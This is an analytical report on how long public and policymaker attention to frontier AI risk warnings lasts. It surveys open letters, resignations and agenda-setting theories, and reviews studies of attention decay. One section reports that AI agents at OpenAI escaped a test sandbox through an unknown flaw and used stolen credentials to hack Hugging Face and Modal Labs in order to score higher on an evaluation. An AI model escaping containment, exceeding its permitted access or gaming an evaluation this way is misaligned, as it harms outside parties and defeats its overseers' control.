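# How long public and policymaker attention to frontier AI risk warnings lasts

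## The warnings and what it means for attention to last

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, scientists, company executives and departing employees have publicly warned that these models could cause a catastrophe. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. They usually stem from worries about misalignment and recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as the risk that a system's goals or behavior diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that appear only once the system has more autonomy. She describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems taking over the design of their own successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people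 could. If a misaligned system improved itself, people might soon be unable to correct it.

Some of the people who give these warnings want governments to license developers, so that a company would need official permission before training or releasing certain models, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine. A duty to test and disclose is weaker, because the company does not have to wait for approval. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes duties to test models, publish a summary of the results and engage an independent evaluator.

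Any such rule has to pass a legislature, and legislatures are slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged in September 2026 that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Whether a warning leads to law may therefore depend on how long people's attention to it lasts and whether it returns after fading.

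### The warnings from March 2023 to February 2026

The sequence began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. If the laboratories did not pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted new regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would cover neither AI research in general nor systems already on the market. Six months after the letter, MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted that no pause had happened.

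Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. He had believed that general AI was decades away, but he told The New York Times that he was now revising that estimate down, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A one-sentence statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most cited researchers, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement doesn't call for any particular law, which probably made it easier to sign.

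On 25 October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, published *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a joint letter calling for licensing.

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on safety, left the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This was more a complaint about one company's priorities than a forecast about humanity. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lichtenberg judges that much of the public took the coverage of that episode as an internal corporate story.

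The next collective warning went further than the pause letter by calling for a ban on work that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures made the call on 22 October 2025, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. They would lift the ban only with strong public support and broad scientific agreement that the work was safe and controllable. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, saw the demand as a requirement for adequate safety measures. He said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", a comment that Hardin (2026) includes among the supporting statements in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

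Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Every warning on the list up to this point rested mainly on argument and expert judgement about systems that did not yet exist.

### The break-ins of July 2026 and the warnings that followed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents did this on their own to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Nolan reports that two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research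 system that OpenAI had not released. They found a previously unknown software flaw that let them out of the test environment, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure about a week after OpenAI, and both companies paused some of their evaluations, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

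The later warnings differ from the earlier ones because they followed these incidents. A skeptic in 2023 could answer that nobody had seen a frontier model act outside its developers' control and harm an outsider. That was no longer true after July 2026, although a contained break-in does little to settle how likely extinction is. In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behavior "a warning shot to us all" and urged the companies to coordinate on slowing development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

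The employees had acted first, on 28 July, when more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling". The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Soares at length and thinks he is too harsh, because a blunter text would have drawn fewer signatures.

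Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave a blunter warning when he resigned on 8 September. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Huamani, his post reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

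Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his two reasons as the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building better AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek wider international cooperation. Altman said he agreed that pacing was needed.

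Critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to bring about regulation that would favor leading firms. Axios reports this charge in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) but doubts it, because dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened in private for months. Axios also concedes that outsiders cannot validate the warnings. The dispute matters here mostly because people who suspect self-interest could stop listening sooner.

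Signatories' demands also changed, from a pause in 2023 to a prohibition in 2025 and tools for "pacing" in July 2026. Zvi cites the move away from words such as "pause" and "shutdown" as one reason so many employees signed. A count of articles containing the word "pause" will therefore miss part of the 2026 record, and might suggest that attention declined when only the wording changed.

### Attention, salience, concern and support for a policy

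Attention is the share of limited time, space or effort that people, news outlets or legislatures give to an issue. Researchers observe it through the pages people open, the stories editors run and the hearings committees hold.

Salience is how prominent an issue is compared with other issues. It can fall even when attention to the issue rises. If a newspaper doubles its coverage of AI in the month a war breaks out, readers see more about AI, but AI matters less to them relative to other issues.

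Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. The question brings the subject to mind, so a person can truthfully answer "very worried" without having thought about AI for a year. Support for a policy is different from concern. People who are worried about AI may still oppose licensing because they distrust the government that would issue the licenses, and others may favor it without being worried because they think large companies need supervision.

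Most of the public can tell pollsters that AI is a threat while the Senate rarely debates it. When the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement in 2023, it cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Yet according to Lichtenberg, the claim that AI could cause extinction stayed largely absent from the Senate floor for years. These sources allow only a rough comparison, because the press release gives neither the pollster nor the wording of the question, and Lichtenberg offers no count of speeches. The measure also matters, because Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, so a count of committee hearings would show attention where a count of floor speeches might show almost none.

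### Peak, half-life, floor and recurrence

"Lasting" is ambiguous even after the choice of what to measure. Four quantities remove most of the ambiguity:

- The height of the peak is the largest value that the measure reaches after a warning, which analysts usually compare with its level before.
- The half-life is the time in which the measure falls to half its earlier value, here counted from the peak.
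- The floor is the level at which the measure settles after the peak. It may be higher than the level before the warning.
- Recurrence is a renewed rise after a new event. An analyst can describe it by the height of the new peak and by the floor that follows.

A simple model ties the first three together. Suppose that a measure starts at a peak *P* and sinks toward a floor *F*, and that it loses half of the remaining distance in every period of length *h*. Then its level at time *t* after the peak is

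A(t) = F + (P − F) × 2^(−t/h).

The period *h* is how long the excess over the floor takes to halve. The measure itself takes longer to halve if the floor is above zero, and it never falls below half its peak if the floor is at least half the peak. Two authors can therefore report different half-lives for the same data if only one of them subtracts the floor.

The following invented series shows how many stories about AI and extinction a group of newspapers runs each week, with a warning in week 0 and a new incident in week 30.

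| Week | Stories |
|---|---|
| Weekly average before the warning | 10 |
| 0 (warning) | 200 |
| 1 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 12 | 40 |
| 26 | 40 |
| 30 (new incident) | 220 |
| 31 | 140 |
| 32 | 100 |
| 52 | 60 |

Two readers of the first 26 weeks of coverage have the numbers right but disagree about whether attention lasted, because they use different measures. The first uses the half-life, the time coverage takes to halve, and reports that the story faded. Coverage fell from 200 stories a week to 100 in about ten days, and by week 12 it had lost four-fifths of its peak. The second uses the floor, the level at which coverage settles, and reports that the story lasted, because half a year after the warning newspapers still ran 40 stories a week, up from 10 before it.

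In the second half of the series, attention recurs. The new peak is only a tenth higher than the previous one, and coverage drops almost as quickly, with a half-life of about twelve days. But it settles at 60 stories instead of 40. If that pattern repeated, attention could grow over the years through short bursts that each looked like a passing fad at the time.

If attention stays higher after a warning than it was before, that does not by itself prove that the warning caused the increase. More people use AI each year, which is enough to increase newspaper coverage of it, so a researcher needs either a measure of attention to the danger specifically or a comparison with AI coverage in general.

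Some familiar figures cannot show attention fading because they are running totals. The superintelligence statement had over 50,000 signatures soon after its launch, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. That total would not fall even if every signatory lost interest. A post's view count has the same problem unless someone records it daily.

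The start is also hard to date. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates the signing by Bengio and hundreds of others to 29 March. A week's difference could ruin an estimate of a half-life that is only a week or two long, though it hardly matters to an estimate of the floor.

The spacing of the AI warnings also limits what can be measured. Seventeen months passed between the OpenAI resignations of May 2024 and the superintelligence statement, long enough for a burst of attention to run its course. In 2026, only seven weeks separated OpenAI's disclosure from Coxon's resignation, and four days separated Coxon's post from Amodei's essay. No one can therefore estimate a separate half-life for Coxon's warning without guessing how attention would have moved if Amodei had not written. New prompts for attention have kept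 arriving since. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (CityNews, 2026), an Associated Press story of 4 December, describes several AI bills and drafts in circulation at the Capitol and a new seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development. The story appeared 87 days after Coxon resigned, and events were still arriving too often for anyone to measure the level at which attention would settle.

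## Theories of how public problems gain and lose attention

Until the 2026 wave of attention settles, theories about other public problems are the next best guide to how long it will last. Political scientists and sociologists have argued since the 1970s about why people take up one problem and drop another. Their theories differ over what ends attention and what it leaves behind, and they imply quite different futures for the AI warnings. None gives a duration in weeks or months.

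### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long Americans would stay interested in the environment. He was writing soon after the first Earth Day, as Gupta (2015) recalls, while concern about pollution was still rising. Downs thought that public alarm about most domestic problems has little to do with whether the problems are getting worse. People grow interested and then bored, in a pattern that he called the issue-attention cycle. It has five stages, which almost always come in this order:

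1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public pays little notice. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people become interested.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. With the alarm comes "euphoric enthusiasm", a belief that society can solve the problem fairly quickly.
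3. People then realize the cost. A solution would take a great deal of money, and large groups would have to give something up. Car traffic causes smog, for example, but millions of people keep buying cars because they value the mobility.
4. Intense interest gradually declines. Some people get discouraged, some suppress thoughts that feel threatening, and others are simply bored. By then another problem has usually reached its own second stage and has the advantage of being new.
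5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. Institutions that governments created during the peak almost always survive and often still have some effect.

The fifth stage of Downs's cycle follows the decline in attention. Downs held that a problem that has been through the cycle receives more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. In the terms used here, he predicted a higher floor. His example of a surviving institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up by the federal government for the War on Poverty. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool program the office had launched, outlived both.

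Because the stages can vary in length, a two-week burst of attention and a three-year one both fit Downs's theory. Downs does specify the order of the stages and a cause for the decline, which is that people come to see what a solution would require of them.

The AI warnings fit Downs's first stage well, since a few researchers were alarmed long before 2023. They fit the second less well, because a statement about extinction contains little euphoria. The fifth stage is harder to apply, because the attention of 2026 could be either the public's first real discovery of the danger or a revival of an issue that people discovered in 2023 and then dropped. Downs gives no rule for telling these apart. If it is a discovery, most of the disillusionment over costs is still to come.

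### Frontier AI risk against Downs's three conditions

Downs thought only some major problems go through the cycle. Those that do generally share three features to some degree, and frontier AI risk has two of them more clearly than the third.

The first condition is that most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does. Downs had in mind poverty, crime and unemployment, each of which hurt millions of Americans but usually less than 15 percent of the population. Everyone else had little in daily life to keep them interested. Frontier AI risk is an extreme case, because the break-ins of July 2026 harmed a few companies and nobody has suffered the catastrophe that the warnings describe. Downs's mechanism depends on daily reminders, and people have to imagine an AI catastrophe. This is true even of people who believe the warnings, although they arguably have a stake that a comfortable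 voter in 1972 did not have in poverty, since an AI catastrophe would spare hardly anyone.

Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most, as the conservative blog Power Line recalls, and nearly everyone breathes polluted air. AI could become a similar issue if many voters lost work to AI systems. They would then have a daily reminder of AI, though of job loss rather than the dangers described in frontier risk warnings. Downs thought that parts of an old problem can become attached to a newer one that dominates attention, so concern about job loss could also renew attention to those warnings.

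His second condition is that the arrangements that cause the harm also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. For instance, American car owners and the highway lobby gained from a rule that kept fuel-tax revenue away from public transport. AI also fits this condition, because developers and investors make money from more capable models and customers want to use them. A licensing rule could delay products people like, so support for the rule may shrink once they notice the delay.

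Downs's account doesn't cover cases in which the beneficiaries themselves raise the alarm. Amodei runs one of the companies he wants to slow down. His position might prolong attention, because reporters cover what a chief executive says, or shorten it if people decide the warning is a sales pitch.

The third condition is that the problem is not, or is no longer, intrinsically exciting. Riots held public attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once the riots stopped or the coverage thinned. AI risk did not meet this condition in early December 2026, because incidents in which software agents escape a test environment and hack a company are exciting. Downs's reasoning implies that attention will decline when such incidents stop or become routine. They may be more likely to become routine than to stop, because a tenth break-in could get less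 coverage than the first even if it did more damage.

The third condition, that a problem has stopped being exciting, risks being circular. If the only evidence for it is that attention has fallen, it cannot explain why attention fell. A fair test needs a separate measure of excitement, such as the number of serious incidents that companies disclose each month.

### Competition for limited space

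Nisbet and Huge (2006) report in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* that critics fault Downs for never specifying the mechanisms behind his cycle and for neglecting rival issues. The second criticism is a little unfair, since his fourth stage includes a newer problem that draws people away. But Downs treated rival issues as one cause among several, while the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made competition between issues central to their account.

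Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as newspapers and legislatures, and each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can hold at once. Unless that capacity grows, a problem can gain attention only if another loses it.

A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a committee has time for 20 hearings a year and divides them according to how pressing its members find each problem. If AI has weight *w* and all other problems together have weight *r*, the number of hearings on AI is

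H = 20 × w / (w + r).

With *w* = 2 and *r* = 6, the committee holds five hearings on AI. If a banking crisis raises *r* to 14, it holds two or three, even if its members are as worried about AI as before. So the half-life of attention to AI could depend mostly on wars, recessions and elections, and a study of the AI warnings alone would not show this.

Real arenas divide their time less smoothly than this. According to Big Think, Hilgartner and Bosk think a problem's survival in the competition depends partly on drama, novelty, the danger of saturation and the rhythm of organizational life. Legislatures have recesses, and editors want something they have not printed before. A fifth open letter about extinction should therefore get less space than the first, unless its content or signatories are new.

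Hilgartner and Bosk infer that problems will return in successive waves, as their promoters compete to stay on the agenda by redefining them. The shift in the AI demands from a pause to "pacing" only weakly supports this, because the milder wording also made the demands easier for employees to sign.

They also describe what happens after attention peaks. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarize it, a few problems reach "celebrity status", a larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups keep them alive, and most remain at the margins. If frontier AI risk settles in the middle group, the lowest level its attention falls to will depend on whether organizations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety can keep their staff and funding. A count of news stories would reflect those resources only indirectly.

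### Focusing events and policy windows

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied oil spills, hurricanes and earthquakes, concentrated on how attention begins. He defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Officials and industry therefore lose their usual head start. Groups that had complained about the problem for years now have an example to point to, and groups that prefer the existing rules have to defend them in public.

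The July 2026 break-ins meet most of this definition. They were sudden, they harmed outside companies, and the lawmakers who called them a warning shot were clearly thinking of greater harm to come. But they were less visible than an oil spill, which leaves damage that can be filmed. Coxon's resignation does not meet the definition, because a resignation harms nobody, yet his post reached a huge audience. Birkland's theory therefore covers only part of the AI record. A theory of attention to AI also has to explain why people sometimes respond to a warning when no harmful event has just occurred.

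Even a well-chosen event can fail. Nisbet and Huge describe the case of StarLink, a genetically modified corn that American regulators had approved only for animal feed. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that it had entered human food. He sent taco shells to a laboratory, which found StarLink in them, then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might take the story. The Washington Post published it on 18 September, and Kraft Foods recalled its taco shells four days later. Aventis, which had developed the corn, dismissed senior executives and faced estimated losses of $100 million. In December, news outlets reported that the Environmental Protection Agency had known about contamination as early as 1997.

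Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest compared with other science and food stories of the time. Polls found little or no effect on public attention, and regulators made incremental changes at most. Nisbet and Huge partly blame the timing, because the story broke during a very close presidential race and then competed with the dispute over the Florida vote count. They also think it mattered that editors gave the story mainly to business and science reporters, who covered it as a matter of industry and regulation, and that it never became a political scandal.

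This suggests tracking which reporters cover AI risk warnings, as well as how much coverage the warnings get. If political reporters stay on the story, more groups are likely to join the dispute. If technology reporters take it back over, the same number of articles may put less pressure on Congress.

Whether attention produces a law also depends on whether a solution is available and the politics are favorable. John Kingdon, a political scientist, separated three streams that usually run independently: the problems people notice, the solutions specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood and changes of government. A policy window opens when the three come together and closes if any one of them drops away. Jones and Baumgartner (2010), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, are convinced by Kingdon's case for studying problems and solutions separately,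 and they think his model is most relevant when a government is considering a new principle. Licensing AI developers would be such a principle.

In Kingdon's model, how long attention needs to last depends on whether a proposal is ready. Three months may be enough for a bill that is already written and has sponsors, but if supporters cannot agree on what to propose, even three years may produce nothing. The AI bills and drafts in circulation by December 2026 are better than none, but differences between them can also divide the legislators whose votes they need.

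### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied policies over decades, so they see short bursts of attention differently. In their account, quiet periods are times of "policy monopoly", when a small group of officials, experts and interested companies makes most of the decisions on a subject. The monopoly rests on an institution that limits who can take part and an idea that is hard to oppose, such as progress or economic growth. When outsiders object, the experts tell them the questions are too technical for them.

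Negative feedback keeps a political system stable. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones compare it to a thermostat, which adds heat when the temperature falls. If one group gains too much, its rivals mobilize and push policy back. Under positive feedback, a change makes further change more likely. For example, politicians talk about an issue because voters are worried, and voters worry more because politicians talk about it. Baumgartner and Jones think that this loop can last for quite some time, and that the two kinds of feedback do not operate on the same issue at once.

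A policy monopoly can break when its opponents offer a new understanding of the issue and people who had ignored the issue become involved. Other committees and agencies then claim authority over it. Jones and Baumgartner argue that the institutions created in such a period often last for decades, after most of the public has turned to something else.

Attention may not have the effect that people giving warnings want. Jones and Baumgartner describe waves of enthusiasm in which politicians create institutions to promote a new policy, often without serious opposition. Nisbet and Huge recount that nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides all enjoyed favorable publicity and helpful rules early on, and that opponents later had to break up those arrangements. A surge of interest in AI's economic promise could likewise leave behind offices meant to speed up its development. Counting all coverage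 of AI together would hide the difference between enthusiasm for AI and concern about its risks.

Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006) write in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* that a rise in government attention to an issue signals that serious policy change is likely. They say that empirical work has refuted political scientists' earlier assumption that politicians lavish attention on issues they intend to do nothing about. Their claim concerns attention inside government, so it gives less support to predictions of policy change based on a viral post.

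### Availability cascades

These theories all apply whether or not the public is right to worry. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, studied how people can come to believe in a danger for poor reasons.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how beliefs about a risk spread when many people rely on the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A striking event usually starts the process, and some people say they are worried. Others, who know little about the subject, take this as evidence and adopt the belief (an informational cascade). Still others privately doubt it but go along because they want approval or fear blame (a reputational cascade). As more people repeat the claim, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible, whether or not it is true.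 Activists or companies that understand the process, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", can try to start a cascade on purpose.

"Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation" counts the alarms over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York and over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, among the costly errors. But it also lists the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade, and argues that campaigns to start cascades often do good by getting people to debate neglected problems. A belief that spread by cascade is therefore not necessarily false.

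Their prediction about duration conflicts with Downs's because it gives boredom only a small role. A mistaken belief "may last indefinitely" if nothing corrects it. Some cascades meet resistance early because people with good information of their own may not follow the crowd.

That exception matters for the AI warnings because many of the people who give them work on the models and know more than their audience. An informational cascade is therefore a poor explanation of why an Anthropic researcher is worried. Social pressure inside a laboratory is a better candidate, because Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can stay within a small group. But a reputational cascade should make public statements more alarmed than people's private views. Axios reported that insiders were afraid in private too, which suggests that their public warnings are not just a response to social pressure, though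 one outlet's account of private conversations cannot rule that out. A cascade is much more plausible among the wider public, who mostly cannot check the claims.

### Where the predictions conflict

| Account | What starts attention | What ends it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downs | Dramatic events, or sometimes other causes, alarm the public | People see the costs, get discouraged or bored, and turn to a newer problem | Institutions from the peak, occasional revivals and a higher average level of attention |
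| Hilgartner and Bosk | Promoters win space with a dramatic or novel claim | Rival problems take the space, or audiences tire of repetition | Some attention, if organized groups keep the problem alive |
| Kingdon | A problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics meet | One of the three moves away | A law, if supporters acted in time |
| Birkland | A sudden harmful event | The event ages and groups stop using it | Sometimes a changed policy, and an example to cite after the next event |
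| Jones and Baumgartner | A new understanding of the issue draws in outsiders | Institutions settle into a new routine | Institutions that can last for decades, until later attention breaks them |
| Kuran and Sunstein | A striking event, followed by repetition | Better information, though the belief may never fade | Beliefs and laws, some sound and some mistaken |

Downs agrees with Hilgartner and Bosk that attention to a problem usually falls, but they give different reasons, which can in principle be tested against each other. If people tire of a problem because of the cost of solving it, attention should fall even when there is little other news. If other problems displace it, attention should last until one of them emerges. Evidence on this question comes from studies of media storms, which are sudden and sustained surges of coverage, and from tests of Downs's cycle on environmental opinion.

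Scholars disagree most sharply about what a decline in attention means. Downs's fourth stage might suggest that the public gave up. Some political scientists criticized him for ignoring how a period of attention reshapes institutions, though he acknowledged this effect in his fifth stage. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that the American government's reorganizations to deal with a subject peaked during the peak of public concern or in the period immediately after it. If AI follows the same pattern, new offices and powers should appear while people are still alarmed or soon afterwards. A long gap with no new institution would suggest that the work is not continuing out of public view.

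Nisbet and Huge give another reason why attention falls. Congress and the White House can handle a dispute in public for a while, but they are badly suited to technical decisions and eventually hand them to an agency. Fewer reporters follow the issue there, the arguments become more technical, and scientists and industry regain influence. Coverage would drop after such a transfer whether the agency did its job well or did whatever the companies wanted, so one would have to look at the agency's powers, staff and decisions to know which had happened.

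### Whether fading is a failure or a correction

People who regard fading attention as a failure can point out that in Downs's fourth stage the public loses interest through discouragement, avoidance or boredom, none of which requires the danger to shrink. With AI, the gap between attention and danger could grow quickly, since companies keep building more capable models while the public thinks about something else. The availability heuristic makes this worse. With no AI catastrophe to remember, people may lower their sense of the risk after a few calm months by more than the evidence justifies. Regulators can reasonably wait for memorable accidents with products such as ladders, but waiting is a poor way to regulate AI because its first major failure might be irreversible.

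Other people think the alarm was too high, so a decline brings it closer to what the risk warrants. In their view, the surge of 2026 reflected how often people heard a frightening claim, which is not evidence that the claim is true. Some of these critics also suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own gain. Others argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, a claim researchers have tested by experiment. The case for cooling off is stronger if Jones and Baumgartner are right that legislatures create institutions in waves of enthusiasm and then keep them for decades, because a bad licensing law passed in a panic could remain in force long after the panic ended.

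People who worry that AI risk warnings will be forgotten have a good reply to the charge that companies issue them out of self-interest. A company's motive does not settle whether its warning is true, and companies can also benefit when an issue gets little attention. Nisbet and Huge show this benefit in the case of plant biotechnology. A series of federal decisions in the late 1980s and early 1990s confined official debate to short-term risks to health and the environment, and early press attention was slight and mostly favorable. Industry and scientists then dominated policy for years. People who distrust AI companies therefore have reason to worry about what those companies would do with so little attention on them.

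Their opponents can accept this and still deny that mass alarm is the remedy. Kuran and Sunstein want governments to rely less on public mood, so they propose better insulation for civil servants from mass demands for regulatory change. They also propose an accessible scientific database of risks, so that people depend less on hearsay. For AI, this would mean a permanent staff that tests models and tracks incidents whether or not the subject is in the news, so that the public could lose interest without much harm.

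Sunstein's approach leaves a good deal to experts. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) dispute it in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that rules about risk also endorse one contested cultural vision over another and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. They concede that hiding it may spare the law some divisive politics, but they want procedures that are both rational and responsive to the public. Relying on experts is harder than usual in AI because they disagree about the size of the danger and many of them work for the companies that a regulator would oversee.

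Researchers can test part of this dispute by checking whether the danger changed before attention fell. A decline in attention would look like a correction if outside evaluators found that new models had stopped breaking out of their test environments, and the scientists who had been most worried lowered their risk estimates. It would look like forgetting if companies kept disclosing break-ins at the same rate while coverage dropped. This test works better for break-ins than for extinction, which has no past cases to count. People who think the extinction risk is small expect quiet years, but so do many who think it is large, at least until a catastrophe happens, so a quiet year does little to show who is right.

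## Decay curves measured in web traffic and social media

Researchers have used web traffic and social media data to measure the decline in attention that these theories describe. Their studies cover plane crashes, storms, celebrity deaths and thousands of ordinary news stories, not AI, but they show how fast attention usually falls after a sudden event.

Studies of these decay curves follow much the same procedure. Researchers count something, such as daily views of one Wikipedia article or daily uses of one hashtag, and often divide the count by the site's total traffic so that growth of the site isn't mistaken for growing interest. They treat the peak as day zero and fit a formula to the data from the days that follow. Many fit the logarithms of the counts, because the first two days would otherwise dominate the fit. To choose between formulas, they compare how much of the variation each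 one explains and penalize those with more adjustable parameters.

How long attention appears to last depends heavily on what is counted. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 Twitter posts over eleven hours, and again after a day. The median post had collected half of its first day's views after 79.5 minutes. Attention to a topic lasts longer than attention to individual posts because people keep writing new ones. The median is also a poor guide to exceptional posts such as Coxon's resignation announcement, since the study did not account for posts that go viral days or months later.

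### Exponential decline after aircraft crashes

The simplest formula is the earlier half-life model with a floor of zero, which gives exponential decline:

A(t) = A₀ × e^(−kt),

Here k is the daily rate of decline. The half-life is ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k, so a rate of 0.4 a day gives a half-life of 1.7 days. The curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) studied Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish. They followed page views for 50 days after the first peak and fitted three connected straight lines to the logarithms of the views, so that each stretch could have its own exponential rate. The fits explained about four-fifths of the variation on average. The first, steep stretch usually ended after 3 to 10 days.

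They found no significant correlation between the number of deaths and either the steepness or the length of that first decline. Peak English page views rose with the death toll, but only among crashes that killed more than about 40 people. For the same number of deaths, a crash by a North American airline drew about 50 times as much attention from English readers as one by an African airline.

A worse crash therefore got more readers but lost them about as quickly. With exponential decline, doubling the peak adds only one half-life to the time before attention falls to any given level. With a half-life of 1.7 days, a peak ten times as high adds less than six days. If attention to AI incidents declines the same way, a more alarming incident will reach more people without holding their attention much longer.

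García-Gavilanes and colleagues also report half-lives of 0.3 to 24 days for the English articles. But they calculated these as one divided by the slope of the line, which gives a longer time than the true half-life.

### Stretched exponentials and power laws

A single exponential that fits the first week usually predicts almost no attention a month later, when in fact some remains. One remedy is the stretched exponential,

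A(t) = A₀ × e^(−c × t^w),

where w lies between 0 and 1. The decline starts fast and slows as the event ages, and a smaller w makes it slow down more.

Wu and Huberman, in *Novelty and Collective Attention* (2007), measured how attention faded on Digg, a website whose users voted for news stories. They recorded the votes for 1,110 popular stories minute by minute and estimated a novelty factor, which describes how the proportional growth in a story's votes slows over time. The factor followed e^(−0.4 × t^0.4), with t in minutes, which is a slower decay than an exponential and a faster one than a power law.

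Wu and Huberman give the half-life of their novelty factor as 69 minutes, but this is the time by which half of the area under the curve has passed. By their formula, the factor itself falls to half its initial value in about four minutes. Pfeffer and colleagues' 79.5 minutes is also the time to reach half of a total, so neither figure is comparable with a half-life that measures how fast the current level falls. Wu and Huberman note that a story usually stayed on Digg's front page for one to two hours, so their result may partly reflect the site's design.

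Wang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion*, found a similar curve in about 3 million votes for 3,553 Digg stories over 36 days, with an exponent w of 0.35. They attribute the decline to competition from new stories, which push old ones farther from the pages where users start browsing. Their constants imply that a story receives roughly half as many votes on its second day as on its first, and about 9 percent as many on its seventh.

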